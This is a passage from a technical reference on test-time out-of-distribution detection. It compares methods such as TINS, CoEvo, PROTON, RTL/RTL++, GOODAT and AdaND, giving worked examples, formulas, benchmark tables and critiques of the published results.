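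To see the effect of the denominator, suppose the ID terms for an ID image add up to $P=60$ and each negative contributes 0.02 to $N$. For an OOD image, suppose $P=50$ and each negative contributes 0.025.

| Negatives in the bank | Score of the ID image | Score of the OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 60/(60+40) = 0.60 | 50/(50+50) = 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 60/(60+80) = 0.43 | 50/(50+100) = 0.33 |

With a threshold of 0.55, the detector accepts the ID image at first but rejects it once the bank has doubled. This can happen even if the new negatives don't resemble the image. Lowering the threshold afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem, because images arrive at different times. An OOD image scored early gets 0.50 and an ID image scored late gets 0.43, so the OOD image ranks higher, even though the ID image would score higher if both were scored at the same bank size.

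TINS replaces the sum over negatives with their average multiplied by the number of ID classes. With 1,000 classes, the ID image's negative term is $1{,}000\times0.02=20$ and its score is 0.75, whether the bank holds 2,000 negatives or 4,000. The OOD image scores 0.67. TINS also randomly splits the negatives into groups, computes a score for each group and averages the scores. With five groups, a single contaminated negative can lower an ID image's score by at most 0.2, since it affects only one group.

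To limit contamination, TINS learns an artificial word for each suspected outlier instead of storing the image's feature. It adjusts the word's embedding $u$ (the vector that represents it inside the text encoder) until the text feature $t$ of "a photo of [$u$]" minimises

$$1-\cos(t,z)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\bigl(1+\cos(t,\mu_c)\bigr)$$

The first part pulls the artificial word towards the image. The second part pushes it away from $\mu_c$, the average feature of 16 training images from class $c$. $\lambda$ is 0.3. TINS then discards the word if, for any class $c$, it matches $\mu_c$ at least as well as the class's real name does.

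The bank holds up to 2,000 of these words and normally keeps those least similar to the ID classes. OODD uses the same rule, which has the same weakness here when a new kind of outlier looks more like ID data. TINS therefore puts displaced words in a buffer. When the buffer is full, TINS combines the half of its words least similar to the ID classes with the words in the bank, then randomly selects from them to fill the new bank.

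Yang and colleagues tested the parts separately on ImageNet. Adding learned words without a safeguard gave an average FPR95 of 44.32%, far worse than NegLabel with no adaptation. Averaging within groups reduced this to 24.00%, shuffling to 9.87%, and the push away from ID classes to 6.68%. The buffer made no real difference in this test, but it lowered the average from 14.11% to 9.60% when the four OOD collections arrived in sequence.

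It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from using several groups. AUROC was 93.67% with one group and 98.51% with five, but 93.67% is also the published figure for the version without safeguards, so the one-group test probably removed something besides the grouping.

TINS keeps CLIP's weights fixed but needs gradients through the text encoder, usually for 30 steps per suspected outlier. Increasing the number of steps from 0 to 40 cut FPR95 from 21.80% to 6.66% but reduced speed from 263 to 105 images per second.

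### Changing the words during the test

Looking up more real words takes less computation than other ways of adapting the text. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds this step to an image memory much like AdaNeg's. When its detector, CoEvo, confidently classifies an image as OOD, it adds the five dictionary words most similar to the image. For a photograph of a lighthouse, these might include "beacon". When it confidently classifies an image as ID, it adds the five least similar words, to cover more of the space outside the known classes.

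CoEvo computes a preliminary score to decide what to add, giving 80% of the weight to text and 20% to images. After the update, it reverses those weights for the final decision, since the image memory should be more reliable. In the ImageNet test, updating only the words reduced FPR95 from 24.97% to 21.77%, and updating only the image memory reduced it to 17.41%. Updating both reduced it to 10.22%, a larger drop than the two separate drops combined.

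The published update rule only adds words, so the growing denominator can be a problem for CoEvo. Tang and colleagues still report lower error than AdaNeg at every ratio of ID to OOD images they tested, up to 100 to 1. They acknowledge that a general word list may work poorly in specialised fields. A hospital would probably need a medical vocabulary and a version of CLIP that works well with it.

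According to the TINS paper, ANTS picks out suspicious test images and the ID classes they resemble, then uses an external language model that accepts images to generate negative labels for both near and far OOD. This could produce more precise labels than a dictionary search, but the detector would depend on a second large model, and a hospital might not be allowed to send scans to a model outside its control. *Activation Matters* (2026) also adapts negative labels at test time.

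### Results on the ImageNet benchmark

The next table compares methods that use the same CLIP model, ViT-B/16. All figures are percentages. The first two columns of figures are averages over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, and the last is an average over the near-OOD collections SSB-hard and NINCO. The table includes three methods not described earlier. EOE and CSP are static methods. EOE uses a language model to suggest outlier names, and CSP extends NegLabel's words with adjectives. The third, InterNeg, is a forerunner of TINS.

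| Method | Adapts at test time | Needs besides CLIP and class names | FPR95 | AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | No | Nothing | 43.93 | 90.82 | 79.02 |
| Modality-gap method, class names only | Yes | Learned class vectors | 30.48 | 92.13 | – |
| EOE | No | Language model | 30.09 | 92.96 | – |
| NegLabel | No | Word list | 25.40 | 94.21 | 69.45 |
| AdaNeg | Yes | Word list | 18.92 | 96.66 | 67.51 |
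| OODD with CLIP | Yes | – | 18.79 | 96.00 | – |
| CSP | No | Word list | 17.51 | 95.76 | 73.14 |
| InterNeg | Yes | Word list, learned embeddings, ID images | 14.04 | 97.43 | 65.43 |
| Modality-gap method | Yes | Word list, learned class vectors | 12.79 | 97.75 | **52.86** |
| CoEvo | Yes | Word list | 10.22 | 97.95 | 64.64 |
| TINS | Yes | Word list, learned embeddings, ID images | **6.72** | **98.51** | 57.88 |

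The figures for AdaNeg, CoEvo, TINS and both versions of the modality-gap method come from those methods' own papers. The figures for MCM and NegLabel come from Zhang and Zhang, CSP's near-OOD figure comes from Tang and colleagues, and the rest come from the TINS paper.

TINS has the lowest average error, but unlike the other leading methods, it uses training images, 16 for each of 1,000 classes. CSP, which never adapts, has a lower FPR95 than AdaNeg, although its AUROC is also lower. A better word list is therefore worth trying before adding a memory.

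Small differences in the table mean little. When Tang and colleagues ran the older methods themselves, AdaNeg's FPR95 was 17.10% rather than 18.92%, and CSP's was 21.33% rather than 17.51%. Their headline 45.98% reduction in FPR95 is relative to AdaNeg's 18.92%, and the absolute reduction is 8.7 points. Yang and colleagues chose some of TINS's settings using the same four OOD collections, so TINS may perform somewhat worse on unfamiliar outliers.

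The ranking is different in the near-OOD column, where the modality-gap method does best with an AUROC of 85.80%. CoEvo's AUROC is 75.37%, below AdaNeg's 76.70%, possibly because CoEvo adds the words closest to a suspected outlier. If the outlier closely resembles a known class, those words are likely to fit real members of the class too.

OODD's outlier store gives mixed results with CLIP. Adding the store to MCM reportedly raises AUROC on three of the four collections but lowers it on Places, from 89.77% to 87.10%. The TINS paper reports 92.51% for OODD with CLIP on Places, so the two tests probably used different starting scores. Many of the scenes in Places include objects from ImageNet's classes, so subtracting similarity to stored scenes could penalise ID images with similar backgrounds.

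### Storing only confident ID images

The ImageNet methods above try to collect better negatives. *PROTON* (Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues, 2026) stores only suspected ID features and is designed for medical vision-language models. When the model gives a class a probability of at least 0.7, PROTON adds the image's feature to a first-in-first-out queue for that class. Each queue holds up to 100 features, and their normalised average $\mu_c$ represents the class. With the sign flipped so that higher means more likely ID, the score is

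$$S(x)=\alpha\max_c p_c-(1-\alpha)\bigl(1-\max_c z\cdot\mu_c\bigr)$$

The first term is MCM, and the second penalises distance from the nearest class average. The weight $\alpha$ varies between 0.3 and 0.7. It falls when MCM scores in the stream become more variable, which Das and colleagues take as a sign that MCM has become unreliable.

The method was tested with FLAIR, a model for retinal photographs, using healthy eyes and diabetic retinopathy as the two in-distribution classes. The figures are AUROC in per cent.

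| OOD images | MCM | PROTON | MCM with detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other eye diseases | 53.9 | 62.7 | 66.7 |
| Ultra-wide-field photographs | 42.4 | 66.3 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet photographs | 76.4 | 84.5 | 82.4 |

PROTON improves on MCM in all three tests, with the largest gain on ultra-wide-field photographs. These come from a different kind of camera but show the same conditions as the ID images, so they aren't OOD under the definition used elsewhere in this reference. Rejecting them makes sense if nobody has tested the classifier on that camera, but it's a fault if the hospital wants the classifier to cope with new equipment.

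The last column is static MCM with bare class names replaced by several levels of clinical description, which experts prepared with ChatGPT's help. It beats PROTON on two of the three tests without storing anything. Combining it with PROTON raised AUROC on the ultra-wide-field photographs only from 87.7% to 88.4%, so the memory is most useful to a team that can't prepare such descriptions.

A queue of ten features per class is enough. It gave an AUROC of 67.1% on the ultra-wide-field photographs, slightly above the 66.3% from the default of 100. Das and colleagues report that the confidence rule adds 3.6 points, but that lowering its cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5 reduces performance by only 0.1. This makes the rule's benefit hard to judge, because with two classes the larger probability is never below 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 admits every image and should be equivalent to having no rule.

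PROTON also uses its stored features only once every class has at least five, and it relies on MCM alone until then. Collecting five per class takes little time when the classes are two common conditions, but if one class is a rare disease, the memory could stay inactive for months.

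## Correcting the score with a regression fitted on test data

A detector can learn from test inputs without keeping their features by fitting a formula that predicts the OOD score from the feature, then using the predictions in place of the original scores. Fan, Wang and colleagues did this with linear regression in *A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) and called the method ETLT. Fan, Liu and colleagues renamed it RTL in *Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) and added a theorem about when it works. The regression is a small add-on module with one weight for each number in the feature.

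### How linear the scores are

The method relies on the observation that OOD scores are roughly linear in the features: a suitably weighted sum of the numbers in a feature vector is fairly close to the score.

In the 2022 preprint, Fan and colleagues reason that a linear formula should approximate the softmax layer's output, because the layer applies a simple function to weighted sums of the feature. This explanation is incomplete, since each class has its own weights, but a single formula has to produce high scores for all ID classes, such as cats and trucks. One formula might still work because a single weighted sum could measure the feature's overall size, and Sun and colleagues found that ID features tend to be larger than OOD features.

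The appendix of *Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) tests the relation on ImageNet with four OOD collections. Its statistics imply that a linear formula explains 47% of the variation in softmax confidence when the outliers are iNaturalist photographs, and 36% when they are textures. For the energy score, the figures are 62% and 54%. All the results are statistically significant, but with more than 55,000 images even a weak relation would be. The relation is moderate, which suits the method because a formula that fit perfectly would reproduce every score and correct nothing.

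### Fitting the formula

Let $z_i$ be the feature of test input $i$ and $s_i$ its original score, from softmax confidence or any other static detector. RTL assumes that

$$s_i=z_i^\top\beta+\varepsilon_i$$

where $\beta$ is a list of weights, $z_i^\top\beta$ is the true score and $\varepsilon_i$ is the detector's error. RTL chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors. With the features stacked as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and the scores in a column $S$, the solution is

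$$\hat\beta=(Z^\top Z)^\dagger Z^\top S$$

The symbol $\dagger$ means the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse where one exists and otherwise gives the smallest weights among those that fit best. Each input's new score is $z_i^\top\hat\beta$.

In effect, RTL trains a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD inputs, using the original scores as noisy labels. An outlier that gets a high score by accident will get a lower one if other inputs with similar features have low scores.

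Four inputs with one feature value each are enough to show this. The detector is overconfident about one of the two outliers in the first case and about both in the second.

| Input | Feature | Score, case 1 | Fitted, case 1 | Score, case 2 | Fitted, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 3 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| ID | 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| OOD | 0 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
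| OOD | 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In case 1, the best-fitting line is 0.42 plus 0.135 times the feature. The overconfident outlier's score drops from 0.95, the highest, to 0.55, below both ID inputs. This works because the other outlier has a low score, which is evidence that small feature values go with unfamiliar inputs. In case 2, the scores contain no such evidence. The slope becomes −0.035, and both outliers still rank above both ID inputs.

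The lines in this example have an intercept, but the published formula doesn't. Without one, a line fitted to positive scores and a single feature that is never negative can't slope downwards, so it would rank case 2 correctly whatever the scores were. With hundreds of features, the weights can have either sign, so omitting the intercept no longer guarantees the correct ranking.

### Removing inputs that fit badly

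A few very wrong scores can pull the whole line towards them. RTL++, the robust version, gives each input its own correction $\gamma_i$ and solves

$$\min_{\beta,\gamma}\sum_i\Bigl[\tfrac12\bigl(s_i-z_i^\top\beta-\gamma_i\bigr)^2+\lambda|\gamma_i|\Bigr]$$

The penalty $\lambda|\gamma_i|$, known as a lasso, sets most corrections to exactly zero, so only inputs far from the line receive a nonzero correction. RTL++ then keeps the fixed percentage of inputs with the smallest corrections and fits the ordinary regression to them. Before fitting the lasso, RTL++ scales each input's features to length one and compresses them, to 32 numbers for ImageNet, to keep the lasso manageable.

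In case 1, the worst-fitting input is the overconfident outlier. Removing it widens the gap between the lowest ID score and the highest OOD score from 0.27 to 0.39. In case 2, the worst-fitting input is the ID input with feature 3, and removing it leaves the slope negative. RTL++ can therefore help with isolated errors, but it may discard good data when most outliers get high scores.

The percentage to keep is hard to choose, because a team without labelled outliers can't tell which setting is better. Keeping 80% worked well on CIFAR-100, but in the preprint the same setting did slightly worse than plain regression on ImageNet. With softmax confidence as the base score, its FPR95 was 48.30%, against 46.83% for plain regression. The 2024 paper keeps 90% or 95% on ImageNet, and there RTL++ does slightly better than plain regression, at 45.97% against 46.85%. (The paper and its appendix disagree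 about which base scores use 90% and which use 95%.)

### Updating the fit as inputs arrive

RTL as described needs the whole test set before it can score anything. The online version processes one batch at a time and keeps only two running sums:

$$A\leftarrow A+Z_b^\top Z_b,\qquad c\leftarrow c+Z_b^\top S_b$$

Here $Z_b$ and $S_b$ hold the current batch's features and original scores. The detector computes $\hat\beta=A^\dagger c$ and scores the batch with it. These are exactly the weights that a regression on all inputs so far would give. For 2,048-dimensional features, the sums contain about 4.2 million numbers and take up 17 megabytes, however many inputs have arrived. An engineer who has logged an input's feature and original score can remove its influence completely by subtracting its terms from both sums.

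With softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, online RTL had an FPR95 of 15.06% in batches of 32 and 14.16% in batches of 1,024, compared with 12.30% for a single fit to the whole test set. The final weights are the same in all three cases, but the online detector has a higher FPR95 because it scores early inputs before it has much data and doesn't rescore them later.

Old inputs count as much as new ones in both sums, so Lee and colleagues object that RTL doesn't explicitly deal with conditions that change over time. If a lens becomes dirty after a million images, the next thousand images will barely affect the fit. Multiplying both sums by a number slightly below one before adding each batch would make old inputs gradually count less. But with a factor of 0.99 and batches of 32, the fit would effectively use only about the last 3,200 inputs, which is too few for 2,048 weights.

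### How much data the regression needs

If the test set has no more inputs than the regression has weights, the regression can usually match every original score exactly, including the wrong ones. The CIFAR networks in these tests have 128 features, and the appendix gives results for progressively smaller test sets. The table shows how much RTL changes softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, in percentage points.

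| ID inputs | OOD inputs | Change in FPR95 | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | −38.87 | +6.11 |
| 1,000 | 200 | −31.70 | +4.17 |
| 500 | 100 | −25.23 | +2.22 |
| 200 | 40 | −11.30 | −2.43 |
| 100 | 20 | +0.04 | −4.90 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With 60 inputs, RTL has no effect. With 120 to 240, it lowers AUROC, probably because the weights still fit individual errors too closely. By 1,200 inputs, about nine times the number of features, it gives most of its benefit. If the same ratio held for an ImageNet network with 2,048 features, the detector would need about 19,000 inputs, or more than five hours of images from a camera that sends one per second. A cautious team could use the original scores until it has collected that many.

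RTL's benefit also depends on the proportion of inputs that are OOD. With 5,000 inputs in total, RTL lowered softmax FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by 38.6 points when 10% were OOD, but by only 14.9 points when 90% were, and at 90% AUROC fell by 1.7 points. Very rare outliers could also be a problem, because if only one input in a thousand is OOD, nearly all the variation in scores is between easy and difficult ID inputs, and the regression will mainly learn to predict difficulty.

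### The ranking theorem

Fan and colleagues prove that RTL can rank every ID input above every OOD input, given two assumptions:

- Some linear formula $z^\top\beta$ already gives every ID input a higher score than every OOD input, by a margin of more than $t$.
- The detector's errors are independent of one another and average zero, and large errors are at least as rare as in a bell curve with standard deviation $\nu$.

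With $n$ inputs whose features vary in $r$ independent directions, the ranking is perfect with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$\frac{t}{\nu}>\min\Bigl\{2\sqrt{2\log(n/\delta)},\;2\sqrt{2r\log(2r/\delta)}\Bigr\}$$

The CIFAR-10 test has 12,000 inputs and 128 features. For a 95% guarantee, the first expression is about 10, and the second is about 94 if the features vary in all 128 directions, so the margin must be about ten times the typical error. With a margin that large, the original scores would also rank everything correctly with 95% probability, because the proof uses the same limit for the fitted errors as for the original ones, so in this case the theorem doesn't show that RTL improves the ranking.

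The second expression is more promising because it doesn't grow with the number of inputs. It becomes smaller than the first after about 320 inputs if $r=2$, but only after more than $10^{24}$ if $r=10$. Fan and colleagues expect $r$ to be small and note that two dimensions roughly describe the features of ImageNet and iNaturalist. However, $r$ counts every direction in which the features vary at all, so a rough description in two dimensions doesn't show that $r$ is small.

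A standard regression result gives a better reason to expect an improvement. If the errors are independent and equally variable, the fitted scores retain, on average, a fraction $r/n$ of the error variance. With 128 features and 12,000 inputs, $r/n$ is about 1%, so the typical error shrinks to about a tenth of its original size. This is also why RTL needs many more inputs than features.

Both arguments depend on the assumption about errors, which real detectors don't satisfy because their errors depend on the input's features. A classifier that confidently mistakes one dog for a cat will probably do the same with the next dog, because the two dogs have similar features. Regression averages out errors that differ between similar inputs, but it keeps errors that similar inputs share, as in case 2 above. The appendix shows photographs of plants and scenes whose scores RTL wrongly raised. Their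 backgrounds resemble those of ID images.

The assumption that a perfect linear formula exists is also doubtful for difficult outliers. In the preprint's plots, a flat boundary separates ID and OOD features fairly well, but Li and colleagues couldn't fully separate their harder collections with a linear classifier, even one trained on correct labels.

### Results in the original tests

The original tests use six OOD datasets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet, each tested separately. ODIN, one of the base scores, changes an image slightly to make the classifier more confident, then uses the classifier's confidence on the changed image as the score. The figures are average FPR95 in per cent.

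| Training data | Base score | Original | RTL | RTL++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 51.37 | **12.30** | 13.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 32.98 | 18.01 | 16.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 35.77 | 37.94 | 35.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 80.21 | 51.63 | **43.73** |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 73.46 | 60.63 | 58.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 74.55 | 51.87 | 51.73 |
| ImageNet | Softmax | 76.96 | 46.85 | **45.97** |
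| ImageNet | Energy | 71.03 | 57.43 | 56.06 |
| ImageNet | ODIN | 72.99 | 53.57 | 54.09 |

Softmax confidence is the worst of the three scores before correction and the best afterwards on every dataset, so a score's performance before correction is a poor guide to choosing a base score for RTL. Softmax confidence may improve more because it never exceeds one and is close to one for many ID inputs, which makes it similar to a yes-or-no label. Energy scores can differ a lot between two ordinary ID inputs, and the regression is also fitted to those differences.

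RTL makes ODIN worse on CIFAR-10, where AUROC also falls, from 90.96% to 86.10%. The effect depends heavily on the outlier dataset. FPR95 improves from 32.5% to 19.0% on iSUN but rises from 15.9% to 37.1% on cropped LSUN scenes. The features don't explain the LSUN result, because RTL with softmax confidence reaches an FPR95 of 0.18% on the same images with the same network. A linear function of the features can therefore separate these scenes from CIFAR-10 images, but fitting the regression to ODIN's scores doesn't produce it. Fan and colleagues don't explain why. ODIN already detected these scenes well, so its errors may correlate with the features in a way that the regression amplifies.

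Gains were smaller on difficult outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, softmax FPR95 on the Places365 scenes fell only from 82.3% to 75.2%, and the energy score's AUROC dropped by about two points. On ImageNet-O, a collection of natural images that fool classifiers, FPR95 fell from 94.3% to 87.2%.

Combining RTL with other improvements can make detection worse. ReAct is a static method that limits unusually large feature values. On ImageNet, adding ReAct to RTL cut FPR95 from 53.3% to 48.9% with ODIN as the base score, but raised it from 46.8% to 67.8% with softmax confidence.

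### The re-test on OpenOOD

Yang and colleagues also tested RTL++ when they evaluated OODD on the OpenOOD benchmark, and RTL++ did much worse than in the original papers. The next table compares RTL++ with the largest logit, a static score. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | OOD | FPR95, largest logit | FPR95, RTL++ | AUROC, largest logit | AUROC, RTL++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 61.32 | **54.03** | 87.52 | **88.76** |
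| CIFAR-10 | Far | **41.68** | 64.30 | **91.10** | 87.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | **55.47** | 63.92 | **81.05** | 79.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | **56.73** | 67.14 | 79.67 | **80.76** |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | **59.76** | 63.99 | **82.90** | 81.02 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 34.03 | **30.38** | 91.11 | **93.11** |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | **67.82** | 71.49 | 76.46 | **76.49** |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | **38.22** | 44.39 | 89.57 | **90.53** |

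RTL++ has worse FPR95 in six of the eight comparisons but better AUROC in five, one of them practically a tie. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K far OOD, its AUROC is slightly better but its FPR95 is worse, perhaps because the regression lowers the scores of a small group of ID inputs.

The largest discrepancy is on CIFAR-10 far OOD, where RTL++ had an FPR95 of 64.30%, compared with 13.50% in the original test with softmax confidence. Part of the gap comes from the choice of outliers. Both OpenOOD and the original test use textures, house numbers and Places365 scenes, but the original test has cropped LSUN, resized LSUN and iSUN instead of handwritten digits. RTL++ did best on those three collections in the original test, with an average FPR95 of 3.6%, compared with 23.4% on the three shared ones.

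The outliers can't account for the whole gap, though. If RTL++ had matched its original results on the shared collections and accepted every handwritten digit, its average over all four collections would have been only 42.5%, or 59% with ODIN, the worst of the original base scores. RTL++ must therefore have done worse on at least some of the shared collections too.

Yang and colleagues' own criticism is that a linear relation is too simple when difficult outliers overlap with ID inputs. This is a reasonable concern about near OOD, but on CIFAR-10 RTL++ beat the largest logit on near OOD and lost on far OOD. Several differences in the set-up could matter more:

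- **Base score.** Yang and colleagues don't state which score they corrected. In the original CIFAR-10 test, the choice moved RTL++'s FPR95 between 13.5% and 35.8%.
- **Network and batch size.** They used ResNet-18, which has 512 features rather than 128, and batches of 512. If they fitted RTL++ to each batch separately and kept 80% of the inputs, about 410 inputs had to determine 512 weights. The fit could then copy those inputs' scores exactly and give the rest very erratic ones. However, the ImageNet-200 test also used ResNet-18 and the same batch size, and there RTL++ improved far OOD detection.
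- **Share of outliers.** The original test had 2,000 outliers to 10,000 ID images. The full collection of handwritten digits has 70,000 images, so if Yang and colleagues used all of it, most inputs in that test were OOD. RTL's benefit shrinks in such a mix, though in the original experiments it didn't turn into a loss this large.

To find out whether the network or the batches caused the drop, an engineer could run the official code on ResNet-18 with the three shared collections, first on the whole test set and then in separate batches of 512. The code is in kfan21's repository *RTL* and supports all the base scores above.

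RTL++ was also slow in the re-test, taking 82 seconds to score the CIFAR-10 test, about 20 times as long as OODD. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the lasso, which plain RTL doesn't use. Plain RTL is the more sensible first choice, since RTL++ improved on it by less than three points in most of the original comparisons, and RTL also has an online version.

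## Training an add-on module while the classifier stays fixed

RTL's regression has an exact solution, so a detector can compute it in one step. More flexible modules usually have no exact solution, so an engineer has to train them by gradient descent, adjusting their parameters a little at a time to reduce a loss. Because test inputs have no labels, the engineer also has to invent a training target, and the module may learn the errors in that target.

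### GOODAT's mask for graphs

GOODAT detects unfamiliar graphs. A molecule, for example, can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node's vector with information from its neighbours, then combines the vectors into one feature for the whole graph.

Suppose a graph $G$ has $n$ nodes with $d$ features each. The matrix $X$ holds the node features, and $A$ has a 1 for each connected pair of nodes. GOODAT adds a mask with one trainable number for every entry of both matrices. Multiplying entry by entry (written $\odot$) gives a subgraph $Z$ and a remainder $Z'$:

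$$Z=(X\odot M_X,\;A\odot M_A),\qquad Z'=(X-X\odot M_X,\;A-A\odot M_A)$$

A bond with a mask value of 0.9 therefore goes mostly into the subgraph.

To train the mask, GOODAT labels every test graph as ID. This is false for the outliers, but the mask looks for the part of each graph that best supports the label, and an outlier shouldn't contain a part that supports it well. Wang and colleagues add three losses together:

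- **Subgraph loss.** The subgraph should predict the label $Y$ while keeping little else about the graph: $L_s=L_{\text{cls}}(q(Y|Z),Y)+\alpha D_{\text{KL}}[p(Z|G)\,\Vert\,r(Z)]$. Here $L_{\text{cls}}$ is a classification loss, $q$ predicts the label, and the second term penalises detail by comparing the subgraph's distribution with a general one, $r$.
- **Remainder loss.** The remainder should do the opposite, so the signs change: $L_m=-L_{\text{cls}}(q(Y|Z'),Y)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}[p(Z'|G)\,\Vert\,r(Z')]$.
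- **Separation loss.** The two parts should overlap little. This loss is their joint density under a Gaussian model with standard deviations $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$:

$$L_d=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_1\sigma_2\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\exp\left[-\frac{1}{2(1-\rho^2)}\left(\frac{Z^2}{\sigma_1^2}-\frac{2\rho ZZ'}{\sigma_1\sigma_2}+\frac{Z'^2}{\sigma_2^2}\right)\right]$$

After training, a high subgraph loss marks a graph as OOD, so under the convention used here the score is $-L_s$.

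Wang and colleagues derive the first two losses from mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. But a label that is the same for every graph reveals nothing, so its mutual information with any subgraph is zero. So the derivation only motivates the losses, and the case for GOODAT depends on its results.

### How well GOODAT works

The main test compared GOODAT with 13 other methods on ten pairs of ID and OOD datasets, eight of them molecular. Each test set contained equal numbers of ID and OOD graphs, and GOODAT trained on the test set before scoring it. Its AUROC was the highest on eight pairs, ranging from 62.5% to 96.4% with an average of 76.9%. The method with the next-best average rank, a self-supervised network with Mahalanobis distance, averaged 70.7%. GOODAT trailed the best method by 4.0 points on one molecular pair and by 2.4 on the social-network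 pair. Wang and colleagues suggest that these graphs have many edges, which may make a compact subgraph less useful.

GOODAT was also tested on 15 anomaly datasets, where the outliers are mostly members of a rare class. It outperformed the other methods on 12, but its AUROC was only 46.0% on the molecules in NCI1 and 44.9% on the collaboration networks in COLLAB. Reversing the scores would have raised both figures, but a team would need labels to know that.

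The next table averages the published AUROC over the ten main pairs for different combinations of losses.

| Losses used to train the mask | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Subgraph only | 63.4% |
| Remainder only | 70.4% |
| Separation only | 71.7% |
| Subgraph and remainder | 76.9% |
| All three | 76.9% |

The separation loss adds nothing on average when the other two losses are used, so an engineer could leave it out. The subgraph loss needs the remainder loss, since on one pair the subgraph loss scored only 39.1% alone but 83.1% when the two were combined. On another pair, Tox21 and SIDER, every combination scored between 68.87% and 68.92%. Training may have made little difference there, so comparing GOODAT with an untrained mask would be worthwhile.

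### Access and cost

Wang and colleagues recommend GOODAT for settings where the network's architecture is private, but training GOODAT's mask requires gradients through that network. If a vendor's interface returned only outputs, an engineer would have to estimate the gradients by changing one mask entry at a time. The mask for a molecule with 20 atoms and ten features per atom has 600 entries, so each training step could take more than 600 queries.

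The paper doesn't report a running time. Each step runs the network forwards and backwards on both the subgraph and the remainder. A backward pass typically takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so each step is equivalent to about six forward passes and 50 steps to about 300, compared with one for a static detector. This may be acceptable for small molecules, but a graph with 10,000 nodes has 100 million entries in its edge mask alone, unless the program stores only existing edges. Because the mask's size depends on the graph, each new graph presumably needs its own training.

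Later methods aim to avoid some of these problems. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries* argues that training a mask during use may be too unstable for real-time work. Its method, BaCa, beat GOODAT on all ten pairs, with an average AUROC gain of 8.37%. But BaCa also trains an attention module to weight its stored features, so the comparison doesn't show that a memory alone is better. Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy-Aware Test-Time Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to remove redundant structure from the graphs.

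*From Subtle to Significant* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIGOOD, which trains a small network to add a correction to each node's vector. SIGOOD treats nodes whose energy rises as OOD, then trains the corrections to widen the difference. Energy has its usual sign here, so higher means less familiar. Anyone implementing the method should check the published formula, which takes the logarithm of the new energy divided by the old. These energies are often negative, and a rise from −4 to −2 gives a ratio of 0.5, whose logarithm is negative, so the formula treats the rise as a fall.

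### Why AdaND separates detection from classification

Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025) introduced AdaND, a module for CLIP, in *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*. They first tested methods that adapt the classifier itself. Tent adjusts the normalisation layers to make predictions more confident. SoTTA does something similar but uses only the inputs with the most confident predictions. TPT adjusts the wording of the class prompts for each image, then resets it.

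The next table shows results with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Each figure is the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of ID images that the system both accepts and classifies correctly, and the share of OOD images it rejects. Frozen CLIP scores 86.5%.

| Method | Adapts on true ID images only | Adapts on images that pass the filter | Adapts on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 89.3% | 77.8% | 69.4% |
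| SoTTA | 89.7% | 86.9% | 85.5% |
| TPT | 88.2% | 85.7% | 80.9% |

Adapting the classifier helped when a perfect filter removed every outlier first, but with the filter a real system would have, Tent and TPT did worse than no adaptation and SoTTA barely improved on it. This is partly because outliers often produced gradients about ten times as large as in-distribution images did, so a few that slipped past the filter could have a large effect on Tent. Training then made the model more confident about outliers, which let more of them through. On house numbers, the share of outliers rejected fell from 98.4% to 52.9%.

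Even with a perfect filter, Tent rejected slightly fewer outliers than frozen CLIP (88.8% versus 91.1%), although it classified ID images better. Better classification therefore doesn't guarantee better detection, which is another reason to use a separate module.

### How AdaND learns

AdaND's detector is a single linear layer that takes CLIP's image feature and produces two outputs, one for ID and one for OOD. It has about 1,000 parameters. For each image, the system does the following:

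1. It computes the MCM score from frozen CLIP and labels the image ID or OOD. The cut-off is the one that best divides recent scores into two compact groups.
2. It adds the image's feature and label to a queue. After every eighth image, it also adds an image of random noise, labelled OOD.
3. When the queue holds 128 entries, it trains the linear layer on them for one step and empties the queue.
4. It uses CLIP's own decision for the first ten training steps, or roughly 1,100 images, and the linear layer's decision after that.

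None of this needs gradients through CLIP. In the published algorithm, the detector's score is the larger of its two output probabilities, but that would also be high when the detector is confident that an input is an outlier. The score should presumably be the probability of the in-distribution output.

The labels always come from frozen CLIP, so the detector's mistakes can't affect its later training labels. When Cao and colleagues used the detector's own decisions as labels instead, results improved on most datasets but got much worse on a few, including ImageNet, where the harmonic mean fell from 73.1% to 41.3%.

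The noise images help when a stream has no outliers. For example, if four ID images score 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, the cut-off still divides them into two groups, and the detector rejects the first two. If two noise images that score 0.1 are added, the most compact division puts the noise in one group and all four ID images in the other.

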